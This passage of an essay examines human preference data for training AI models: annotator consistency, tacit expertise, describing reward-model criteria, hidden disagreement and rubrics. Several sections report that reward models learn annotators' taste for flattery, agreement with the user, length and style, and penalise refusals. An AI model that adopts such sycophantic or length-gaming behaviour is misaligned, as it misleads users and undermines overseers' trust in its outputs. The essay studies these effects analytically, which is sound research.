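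In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and on average people rated the second reactor request 15 points lower. The annotators may have been reacting to the wording, or noticed a difference that the researcher thought unimportant.

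The main result is that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Nobody rated a request twice, so inconsistency here was measured across different requests. The researchers compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within one theme with how much they varied in random groups of requests. An annotator who distinguishes a question about a chief executive's degree from a question about schoolchildren's records, even if she would repeat both ratings exactly, will look less consistent than one who thinks all requests about privacy are equally harmful.

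The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too lenient, but the gap could partly reflect that people who draw finer distinctions find fewer requests harmful. In simulated panels of five annotators, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The researchers don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, and they didn't test the effect of removing a random half of the annotators. The verdicts depend on whose ratings developers keep, but that doesn't make the discarded ratings arbitrary. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering out less consistent annotators improves reward models.

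They suggest showing each annotator 5% to 8% of her items twice, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, and estimate that the lower rate would add $250 to a $5,000 job. That many repeats will expose most people who answer at random, but it is too few to measure anyone's self-agreement precisely. An annotator who gives the same answer both times on 16 of 20 repeated items could have a true self-agreement rate anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

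### Learning to see a pinhead

An unexplained judgement can be shown to be right only if something reveals the answer, as happens with day-old chicks. Hatcheries want to separate the sexes before they spend money on feeding males, but the visible difference is a bump about the size of a pinhead. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), expert sexers say they often have no idea how they decide.

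Employers didn't need chick sexers to explain their judgements because the results could be checked. Experts checked trainees' birds, and when sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open to find out its sex. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professionals, whose reported best accuracy averaged 99.4% at about 960 birds an hour.

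Biederman and Shiffrar watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part in a set of photographs. When they compared the circled parts, they saw that the genital bump was round in males and flat or pointed in females. They put this on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. Novices classified 60.5% of 18 photographs correctly before reading it and 84% afterwards. A second group, who tried twice without instructions, dropped from 59% to 54%. Professionals scored 72% on the same photographs.

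The novices were not better than the professionals at the actual job. Most of the pictures showed rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can press on the bump to see its shape better. After the instructions, the novices tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals did. Across the pictures, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that the professionals had been relying largely on the same feature. Some professionals already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so the criterion was at least partly recognised, but nobody had given it to trainees as a simple diagram.

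### Where could an annotator have learned this?

Kahneman documented errors of intuition, while Klein studied experts such as fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but mostly agreed. In their view, an intuition can be trusted only if the situation contains cues that reliably indicate the answer, even if the expert can't say what they are, and the expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn them. They add that people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill, so an annotator's confidence can't replace either condition.

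One of their examples is a group of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't describe how they did it. Researchers took them through particular cases and found a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The nurses had seen many sick babies and had later learned which ones were infected.

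People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands afterwards, so he infected the next patient whose illness he predicted.

Annotation rarely provides the second condition. The annotator who picks message A never hears from the bereaved colleague. Bai and colleagues' workers did get agreement scores from reviewers, but an annotator who learns from such scores learns what her reviewers like. If they like long answers, she will learn to choose them, and she will believe she is improving because her scores are rising.

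Still, an annotator may have learned her judgement before she took the job. Most adults have received clumsy condolences and have seen how people react to kind ones. So the conditions apply to the experience behind a judgement, wherever she gained it. They also apply to each skill separately, because most professionals are expert in only some parts of their work. A doctor who judges a chatbot's medical advice may have had years of feedback on her diagnoses, but hardly any on whether patients understood her explanations.

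Sometimes developers only want to know what people like. If an annotator is asked which of two jokes she finds funnier, no later event could prove her wrong. The only useful tests are whether she gives the same answer when asked again and whether her answer stays the same when irrelevant details change.

### Stable biases and changing minds

An annotator who always picks the longer message will have perfect self-agreement. If her colleagues do the same, they will all agree, and swapping the messages' positions on the screen won't change their choices. Stability is evidence that a judgement isn't random, but it doesn't show that the judgement is good. To catch this bias, someone would have to suspect it and write pairs that differ in length but little else. They would also have to decide that length is irrelevant. That is easy to decide about a message's position on the screen but harder to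 decide about its length, because a short condolence can be kinder than a long one.

Some biases might come and go with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained strain, perhaps from reading about abuse or self-harm, may start to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Annotators who work under the same conditions could shift together, and checking whether they agree would then miss the bias. Suppose that 20% of judgements come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to pick the supportive reply. An even split would become 53% to 47% in favour of that reply, and collecting more judgements under the same conditions wouldn't correct the skew.

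This argument shows that the bias would survive averaging if it existed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the bias exists. Their numbers are illustrative, the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and they have only planned a pilot study. The pilot would examine replies from publicly available models, but any warmth in them might be a company's deliberate choice. A more direct test would check whether annotators' preference for supportive replies grows as they read more distressing material, but it would require records that companies keep private.

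Judgements can also be unstable because the annotator is improving. Graders often revise their criteria as they go. Someone who judges two hundred condolences may start to notice things she missed at first, and a retest will then count her improvement as inconsistency. The measure that Boerstler and colleagues used has the same weakness, because a participant who chose patient A ten times and then patient B ten times would score 50%, the same as one who alternated.

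The order of her answers would help show whether she is learning or guessing. Someone who is learning should change her mind and mostly keep the new answer, while someone who is guessing will go back and forth. Strain could also push her answers steadily in one direction, but that effect should fade after a holiday, while what she has learned should last. Her supervisor could also show her both messages again, with the reasons for each choice, and ask which choice she now stands by. It would be better not to tell her which she made most recently, since Wu's participants often defended a choice simply because the screen labelled it as theirs.

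## What do preference data contain that annotators never said?

An annotator's choices can reveal what matters to her even if she never explains them. Psychologists have used policy capturing to infer people's criteria from their choices for more than half a century, and AI researchers now apply similar methods to very large collections of choices.

### When a model of the judge beats the judge

In Goldberg's 1970 study, 29 clinicians judged whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to match that clinician's judgements as closely as possible, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. These formulas mostly beat the clinicians they were fitted to. On average, the formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual diagnoses, compared with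 0.28 for the clinicians' judgements.

A short calculation shows how consistency alone can make the copy more accurate than the original. Suppose each of a clinician's judgements is what her formula predicts plus something left over. If the leftover part has nothing to do with the patient's condition, perhaps because she was tired or had just seen three psychotic patients in a row, then:

clinician's accuracy = formula's accuracy × c

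Accuracy here means correlation with the diagnoses, and c is the correlation between the clinician's judgements and her formula's predictions. If the formula's accuracy is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the clinician's accuracy is 0.4. Unless she follows her formula perfectly, it will be more accurate than she is, because it is always consistent.

The leftover part could also contain skill. Two of the scores might mean something together that neither means alone, and the clinician might respond to this without being able to say so. A formula that only adds the scores would miss it, so she might beat her formula. A meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth (2008), covering 249 judgement tasks from 86 articles, suggests that such skill usually contributed little. On average, people's judgements correlated at about 0.56 with the outcome, while the reported averages imply about 0.65 for formulas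 fitted to those judgements. With c at about 0.80, the part of people's judgements that the formulas captured accounts for 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52 of their 0.56, leaving only 0.04 for everything else.

In most studies of this kind, though, the researchers choose the features and list them for the judges, so a judge who is good at noticing features can't use that skill. The results also don't show that the formulas captured a subtle weighting. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes describes replacing the fitted weights with random ones, keeping only whether each feature should count for or against. On Goldberg's patients, these random formulas averaged 0.30, and a formula with equal weights reached 0.34. When students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, they averaged 0.33, the formulas fitted to their predictions averaged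 0.50, and random formulas averaged 0.51. So most of what was worth copying from the judges was whether each feature counted for or against, which many of them could probably have stated.

### Putting a reward model into words

A reward model is also a model of its judges, and consistency may be one reason why Bai and colleagues' reward models did better than people on a separate test. But nobody can read a reward model's criteria from its billions of weights. Preference data also rarely include an independent correct answer, such as a patient's diagnosis, so researchers who try to describe the criteria can usually check only how well their description predicts the annotators' choices.

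Early attempts began with a fixed list of features. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used 15,000 helpfulness comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). A language model compared the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own opinions. A simple regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from its training data. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. In the same year, Dongyoung Go and colleagues built a reward model from 13 features in much the same way. A language model scored each reply on each feature, and a regression produced readable weights.

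To compare such results, define the describable share of a dataset as:

describable share = (accuracy of described features − 50%) / (accuracy of opaque model − 50%)

Subtracting 50% from each accuracy removes what guessing would achieve. In the work by Sharma and colleagues, this leaves 21.3 points for the 23 short phrases and 22 for the large model, a share of 97%. The phrases seem to capture almost everything the large model had learned about these choices.

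A fixed list of features can contain only what its authors thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find the features automatically. They start from embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. For each pair of replies, they subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild each difference from about four of 32 possible features. Because the network can use so few at a time, each feature tends to capture one recognisable contrast, such as whether a reply uses emojis.

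A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and briefly describes the feature. Another model checks the description against 300 further pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a reply's chance of winning, holding length constant. Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets, after removing questions with a single correct answer.

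They report prediction as AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability of "A wins" to a random pair in which A won than to a random pair in which A lost. Guessing again scores 50%, so the same formula works, but the resulting shares aren't strictly comparable with those based on accuracy. The opaque models used for comparison in the five datasets below are reward models with 3 billion parameters.

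| Dataset | Features | Reward model | Describable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (votes on a public website) | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM (conversations that often concern contested topics) | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment (replies written to express varied values) | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (upvotes on comments) | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF (the data of Bai and colleagues) | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

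The average is 67%, but the regression used the features' numerical values, which the verbal descriptions match only loosely. Across all seven datasets, the average correlation between a feature and its description was 0.33, and about 20 of the 32 features had a description that passed a test of statistical significance. The share that anyone has put into words is therefore probably lower.

The 30% for HH-RLHF is also far below the 97% calculated from Sharma and colleagues' figures for part of the same data. The two analyses used different selections of pairs, but a bigger reason is probably that their features contain different amounts of knowledge. A language model has to know the facts to decide which reply is more truthful, and the word "truthful" doesn't supply them. A short list of such words can have a very high describable share because whoever applies the words supplies most of the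 judgement.

### How much of the accuracy belongs to the reader?

Methods that turn choices into written principles have the same problem. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show a language model one pair of replies at a time, reveal which reply won, and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Like a person explaining a choice afterwards, the model might simply produce a plausible theory. Unlike most people's explanations, however, each principle is then tested on many other pairs. The researchers group similar principles, keep one from each group, and retain those that predict more choices correctly than incorrectly. Another language model then tries to reproduce the choices by following the final list.

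On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary requests with human verdicts, giving GPT-4o the list worked about as well as telling it to pick the better reply. GPT-4o already shared most of the annotators' preferences, so this result doesn't show whether the list contributed anything. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every verdict and derived a new list from 65 of the reversed pairs. On other pairs, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed verdicts without the list and 66% with it. GPT-4o's own preferences could only have lowered that score, so the list must have carried information about the verdicts. The older GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same lists. In a comparison across several datasets, a reward model fine-tuned on the same few examples did worse than the lists, though Findeis and colleagues expect that one trained on plenty of data might do better.

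Xie, Huang and colleagues claim to have outperformed a reward model using very little data. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (2025), earlier called *Auto-Rubric*, a language model writes a rubric for one preference pair, checks whether a judge using that rubric picks the recorded winner, and revises the rubric until the judge does. A selection step keeps the criteria that differ most from one another. After 70 pairs, new criteria added nothing, and the researchers grouped about 60 criteria under five headings, such as factual accuracy and clear presentation. With this rubric, a language model of 8 billion parameters scored 80.9% on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with 78.2% for a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs.

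By the formula above, the describable share would be 110%. Most questions in this benchmark offer four replies, so guessing gets 25%, and correcting for that lowers the share to 105%. A more serious problem is that the same judge scored 74.4% with no rubric, so an empty list would have a describable share of 93%. The 70 pairs added 6.5 points to the judge's score, which is useful but much less remarkable than replacing 26 million pairs. A stronger reward model in the same comparison scored 86.5%. The benchmark also doesn't contain further choices by the annotators who judged the 70 pairs, so a high score on it doesn't show that the rubric describes their criteria.

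In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results depend on the way principles are applied. They used six language models to derive lists of principles from three datasets, then applied each list in different ways. When a model read the whole list and gave a verdict, it matched people's choices 64.5% of the time. When each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided, the figure was 60.7%. The two procedures agreed on only 73% of pairs. A model that reads the whole list can decide which principles matter most and fall back on its own idea of a good answer, so some of its accuracy does not come from the written principles.

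Different models can interpret the same principle differently. When two models both thought a principle applied to a pair of replies, they agreed on which reply it favoured roughly 72% of the time, while one model asked repeatedly agreed with itself about 81% of the time. Rewriting the principles using examples they got wrong raised the accuracy of majority voting to 64.6%, close to the 65.5% achieved by a model reading the rewritten list. The rewriting didn't make different models agree much more about what the principles meant.

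Clifford and colleagues also tried to turn the principles into flowcharts, which consider one principle at a time, but these matched only 58.0% of the choices. They prove that a flowchart needs at least 2^((d − 1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among d principles, where d is odd. For 29 principles that is 16,384 endpoints, even though the rule is just "go with the majority". So a judgement may follow a very short rule that can be written down, even if no flowchart that a person could follow reproduces it.

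A rubric's success also does not show that people used every criterion in it. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) took an existing collection of machine-written rubrics, most of which had at least seven items. They randomly removed up to three items and retrained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy, originally 95.65%, never changed by more than 0.42 percentage points. Some of the removed items presumably repeated others, and some may have had nothing to do with why anyone preferred the reply.

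### What the descriptions leave out

If an opaque model predicts the annotators' choices better than described features do, it has found some further regularity in them, which might be tacit judgement. The difference isn't random error by the annotators, because neither model can predict that. A feature such as "mentions something particular about the person who died" would miss the difference between the tomatoes and the motorbike, but a reward model trained on enough condolences might learn it.

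The describing method may also have missed ordinary criteria that are easy to state, such as whether a reply answers the question. This seems to explain much of the gap for HH-RLHF, where the reward model has an AUC of 0.789 and the 32 features have 0.587. Movva and colleagues also tested a regression on all 1,536 numbers in the embeddings, without trying to describe them, and it reached only 0.647. About 70% of the gap was therefore present before the description step. The embeddings covered the replies but not the user's request, so the method couldn't detect whether a reply answered it. When the researchers added information about how the request and reply interact, the AUC rose to 0.674.

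The opaque model may instead have learned cues that have little to do with quality, such as small differences in length or the habits of whichever language model wrote a reply. One benchmark, RM-Bench, includes hard cases in which the worse reply has the more impressive style. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, an opaque reward model of 8 billion parameters got 46.6% of these right, slightly worse than guessing. Their system of the same size, which writes a short rubric before judging, got 81.0%. On an older benchmark without such cases, the two scored almost the same, at 92.5% and 92.0%.

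Xie and colleagues found something similar when they used their rubric to train a chat model. It won 54.2% of contests on a standard test, close to the 55.1% that earlier researchers had reported for a model trained with an opaque reward model. After an adjustment for length and formatting, the rubric-trained model won 57.0% and the other model 50.3%. In such cases, a description that predicts slightly fewer of the annotators' choices may be better to train on, because it leaves out preferences that the model is better off not learning.

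To see which explanation applies, researchers could collect the pairs where a reward model predicts the annotators' choice correctly and the described features don't. Writers could then remove differences in length, layout and verbal habits while keeping the content, and fresh annotators could compare the edited versions. If they still mostly prefer the responses that won originally, the reward model had probably picked up a real difference missing from the description. If the preferences disappear, it was probably relying on style. The writers would have to edit carefully, because verbal habits may be most of what matters in a condolence.

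The describable share also does not measure tacit judgements that the opaque model failed to learn. A model that predicts 72% of choices may be well short of the limit set by annotators' self-agreement, and the gap could reflect a good deal of annotator skill that the model missed.

### Tastes that annotators might disown

Annotators can already state some of what these methods recover. In part of the Community Alignment data, people had written down why they preferred a reply. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 of these explanations, which their method had never used, and had a language model check them against the features active in each pair. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Every feature matched at least 32 explanations, so at least a few annotators could put each one into words. However, the standard for a match was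 fairly loose, because an annotator only had to mention the same subject as the feature and could be praising what the feature was supposed to count against.

Preference data also reveal preferences that few annotators would admit to a supervisor, such as for wordiness and flattery. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to nearly every pair, and in those pairs it matched 57.1% of choices in data from Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. A preference for numbered lists applied to only 12% of pairs in AlpacaEval but matched 73.4% of the choices in those pairs. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's existing beliefs was among the best predictors that a response would be preferred.

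Findeis and colleagues warn that none of this shows what the annotators were thinking. Several lists of criteria may fit the same choices equally well, and an annotator who picked long replies may have been looking for detail rather than length.

A feature that predicts annotators' choices can be misleading about their criterion. In Community Alignment, a reply that emphasised environmental sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to win, although about three quarters of the annotators described their politics as centre or left. One such reply urged someone who wanted elegant outfits for a formal event to rent or buy second-hand, and another told a beginner who wanted to build a website about hosting companies that use renewable energy. The annotators probably disliked being told about something they hadn't asked about. "Dislikes sustainability" predicts their choices well but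 gets their criterion wrong, and a reward model trained on those choices could mark down sustainability even for a user who does want to know about renewable energy.

Developers sometimes have more reason than annotators to reject a preference in the data. On Arena, refusing a request made a reply 31 points less likely to win. In the clearest examples, the user had asked for sexual or otherwise offensive material, and one model declined while the other supplied it. Those users may have known exactly what they wanted. But a reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on these votes got only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions right, where guessing would get 25%. Because they had a description of the preference, they could reverse the verdicts on only the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, which raised the score to 46.2% with no measurable loss elsewhere.

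### When annotators have different criteria

A description of a whole dataset can also hide disagreement among its annotators. In Community Alignment, annotators generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Standard training gives each reply one score, whoever is judging, so it can't represent both groups.

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell call this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but doesn't appear in the data. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), they show that when there is hidden context, standard training combines people's preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it would beat a randomly chosen alternative.

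Suppose annotators compare three condolence messages. One says "I'm praying for you and your dad", another mentions the tomatoes, and the third is a form letter. 60% of the annotators are religious, but nobody records which ones.

- The religious annotators put the prayer first, the tomatoes second and the form letter third.
- The others put the tomatoes first, the form letter second and the prayer third.

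The prayer beats each of its rivals 60% of the time. The tomato message beats the prayer only 40% of the time, but it beats the form letter every time, so its average win rate is 70%. If each pair comes up equally often, the reward model gives the tomato message the highest score. The Bradley-Terry formula, fitted to these results, predicts that 58% of annotators would choose the tomato message over the prayer, but only 40% did.

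That may be a good outcome, because the tomato message is at least second choice for everyone. But nobody decided that compromises should win. The model learns to write the tomato message only because the developers included the form letter, which nobody puts first. Without it, the prayer would have won by 60% to 40%. Neither result would help a user whose colleague is devout, or one whose colleague would find a prayer presumptuous.

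Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a model to predict a range of scores for each reply, so that developers can use a wide range as a sign of hidden disagreement. If the records show who made each choice, developers can also model individual preferences. Movva and colleagues gave each annotator her own weight for paragraphs versus lists and kept the other weights the same for everyone. With 16 conversations from each person, this improved the prediction of her other choices by about 1.1%. The gain is small, but it comes from a single feature that developers can safely adjust to personal taste.

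### Separating values from mistakes

Suppose every annotator picks the longer message. Developers would like to know whether the annotators value length or are making a mistake, but the same choices fit both accounts. In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into her values and a planner, the process that turns those values into choices, including all its errors. They show that many combinations of the two produce the same choices, even when the values are opposite.

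| What she values | How she chooses | What she picks |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Reliably picks what she values | The longer message |
| Brevity | Reliably picks the opposite of what she values | The longer message |
| Kindness | Mistakes length for kindness | The longer message |
| Nothing | Picks the longer message out of habit | The longer message |

Showing her another thousand pairs won't help, because all four theories predict the same choice every time.

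Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't identify an annotator's values by preferring the simplest theory that fits her choices, as scientists do when many theories fit their data. Any complete theory of the annotator has to generate her choices, so it can't be much simpler than the shortest description of them. The theory that she values nothing and acts from habit consists of that description and almost nothing else, so it is about as simple as a theory can be. The theory that she values brevity but always mistakenly chooses the longer answer is only slightly longer than the theory that she values length, since it just reverses the values and then reverses the choice. The theory that she values kindness and misjudges it has to describe both kindness and a particular kind of error, so a preference for simplicity counts against it, even though it may well be true.

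Goldberg could separate the clinicians' skill from their errors because he had the diagnoses. People can judge each other's mistakes because they assume a good deal about what human beings want and how they go wrong. Training on preferences also relies on an assumption, which is that errors are random and happen mostly in close calls. An annotator who consistently mistakes length for kindness violates that assumption, so the reward model will treat length as something she values.

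Her supervisor could show her two messages that differ only in length and ask which is kinder. If she picks the shorter one after thinking about it, he might reasonably count her earlier choices as mistakes. He would be assuming that her considered answer is a better guide to what she values than her quick ones, which he could not learn from the quick answers alone, however many he collected.

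## Does writing criteria down improve judgements or distort them?

A supervisor who has worked out what makes a condolence message good could write it down and ask every annotator to follow it. Universities have asked markers to follow written criteria for decades, because marking without them can be very inconsistent. Gibbs (2024), in *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement*, recalls a review from over 40 years ago in which some studies found that marks depended more on the marker than on the student. When Gibbs had several people mark the same final-year projects, most projects got marks one or two degree classes apart. Jonsson and Svingby (2007) reviewed 75 studies of rubrics and concluded that rubrics can make marking more consistent, especially if they are specific to the task and come with sample answers or training.

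Universities also use written criteria to be accountable. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) lists the usual reasons: students know in advance what markers want, everyone faces the same standard, and students can see how they were graded and what to improve. A language model is not owed an explanation of its grade, but people who train or use the model may want to know what its developers rewarded, and they can learn more from a list of criteria than from a million unexplained choices.

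### Gains in training

Developers can train a model on mathematics by checking its final answers, but they can't check a condolence or most medical advice this way. Rubrics let them use similar training methods on such tasks. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric for each question, using a good answer as a guide. On a benchmark of medical conversations, models trained with these rubrics scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a language model's overall ratings. The instructions for writing the rubrics treat critical facts and safety checks as essential and style as optional, which makes sense for medical questions but would suit condolences poorly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining exact checks for questions with one answer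 and rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone.

A rubric written before training can't anticipate everything the model will learn to do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two replies both say so and get full marks, although one adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility.

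Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria during training. It starts with human-written rubrics of about 10 criteria for an everyday request and 18 for a question in science or mathematics. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of replies, each with one reply from the model in training and one from an earlier version. It turns any differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, usually about eight. Another language model then checks each reply against the longer list. They tested the trained models on several benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the trained models' replies with those of a reference model.

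| Training signal | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| A language model's overall ratings | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Rubrics written by a language model | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| Rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus criteria found by reading single replies | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus criteria found by comparing replies | 55.0% | 30.4% |

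Rezaei and colleagues report that added criteria produced gains of up to 8 percentage points over fixed human-written rubrics. Comparing replies also revealed more useful criteria than reading them one at a time. But after the adjustment for length, the human-written rubrics produced no gain on this test, and the added criteria produced a gain of only 2.4 points. A reply that satisfies ten criteria will tend to be long, so some of the improvement may have come from padding. One language model wrote the new criteria and another judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that the additions match what any annotator cared about.

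A short proof supports the method. It assumes that the true value of a reply is a weighted sum:

true value = (weights × stated criteria) + (weights × missing criteria)

The error in each training step then can't exceed the total weight of the missing criteria, multiplied by a factor that depends on the model. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this limit. The proof assumes that the value of the whole is the sum of its parts, which critics of university rubrics dispute.

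### Good on every criterion, and still mediocre

Sadler discusses essays, designs, performances and other work in which students can succeed in very different ways. In analytic grading, a marker scores each criterion separately and combines the scores by a rule. In holistic grading, the marker judges the work as a whole and gives reasons afterwards. Experienced markers often notice that the two methods give different results. They may find a piece of work brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, so it can't get the top grade under the rule. They may also find a piece mediocre although it does well on every criterion.

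The condolence rubric from earlier gives 3 points for sympathy, 2 for something particular about the father and 1 for not assuming religious belief. It can fail in both ways. "I'm so sorry about your dad. I loved his tomatoes. Could you take my shift on the day of the funeral?" gets all 6 points. "I'm coming round on Sunday with soup, and you needn't talk" may get only 1, although many people would rather receive it.

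One reason is that any list leaves things out. Rubrics for written work commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once assembled more than 50 from published lists and could have added more. Some qualities may be impossible to put into words, a point on which he cites Polanyi.

Adding up points also lets strengths make up for any weakness, so the sympathy and the tomatoes offset the request about the shift. A marker may instead require a minimum on every criterion, or let one superb quality excuse several faults. Criteria can also interact. For example, mentioning something specific about the dead man helps unless it is the motorbike that killed him. Six criteria can combine in 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, and the usual formula leaves out all of these possible interactions.

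Sadler uses "indeterminacy" to mean that the criteria and the rule for combining them can't, by themselves, produce the right grade for every piece of work. Clearer wording wouldn't solve that, although it would fix vagueness.

Someone could add a clause to the rubric for each failure, such as a 10-point penalty for asking a favour, but choosing the clauses would take the judgement that the rubric was supposed to make unnecessary. A rubric with ten yes-or-no criteria could in principle include all 1,013 combinations of two or more, and somebody would have to notice the few that mattered.

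Sadler's argument is weaker on whether to trust the holistic grade or the rubric's. His evidence comes from conversations with academics, and he doesn't count how often the two grades disagree. When they do, he thinks the holistic grade can be truer because it can take more into account. But he also lists ways in which holistic grades go wrong. Markers are harsher on an average essay if they have just read several good ones, and they drift towards leniency or severity in a long session. Goldberg's clinicians could also take more into account than the formulas fitted to their judgements, yet the formulas did better. Sadler's answer is that essays, unlike patients, have no later diagnosis to show who was right. Without one, neither grade can be proved right.

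He does propose a test that developers could borrow. A set of criteria is sufficient if nobody can find or create work that is outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. Annotators could spend an afternoon trying to write replies that a rubric misjudges, like the two messages above.

### What markers do with the criteria

A rubric may not show how markers reach a grade, because they may not judge each criterion separately. In *Mark my words* (Bloxham, Boyd and Orr, 2011), twelve lecturers at two English universities thought aloud while each graded two of their own students' assignments. They judged each assignment as a whole. Many never used the written criteria, and those who did mostly used them afterwards, to refine, check or justify a grade they had already chosen. They also compared students with each other, which grading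 by fixed criteria is supposed to prevent. The lecturers were volunteers and marked only two pieces each, but earlier researchers had also found markers working backwards from an overall grade to the scores for individual criteria.

This could mislead a company that collects scores for each criterion. If an annotator decides that a message deserves 5 out of 6 and then distributes the points to fit, the scores will add up to her verdict, and the rubric will seem to explain a judgement she made before applying it. Asking one group of annotators for overall verdicts and another for the separate scores would reveal the problem.

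Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues (2016), in *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*, tried to find the criteria that 24 experienced assessors in four subjects actually used. They adapted the repertory grid, an interview method in which people typically say how two items resemble each other and differ from a third. The assessors chose different criteria, ranked them differently and scored the same work differently on them. Among the historians, some of the inconsistency arose because assessors gave the same criterion different meanings or weights. The researchers concluded that some variation is inevitable and that universities should admit this to students. (Some schools have replaced such scores with comparisons between pupils' work, which the next section describes.)

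### When explaining changes the answer

Writing criteria down might also change the judgement. In "Thinking Too Much" (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams, which trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the rest answered unrelated questions. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the trained tasters' ratings, compared with 0.11 for students who gave reasons.

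The experts aren't an obvious standard for what a student should enjoy. A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues used people's own satisfaction instead. People chose a poster to take home, and some weeks later those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied with their posters than those who hadn't.

Putting taste into words doesn't always distort it, since the magazine's tasters had scored the jams on 16 characteristics, including sweetness and aroma, and had been trained in what those words meant. The students had to use whatever reasons came to mind, and probably adjusted their ratings to fit them. An annotator with no practice in discussing condolence messages could do the same. If "it's too short" is the only fault she can name in a message she likes, she may begin to like it less.

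Research on recognising faces, which Polanyi used as an example of knowledge people can't put into words, produced a similar finding. In 1990 Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber. Those people were about 25 percentage points less likely than the others to pick him out of a line-up, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Alogna and colleagues (2014) coordinated a replication in about thirty laboratories. Describing the robber reduced correct identifications by only 4 points when people did it straight after the video, about 20 minutes before the line-up, but by 16 points when they did it after a 20-minute delay, shortly before the line-up.

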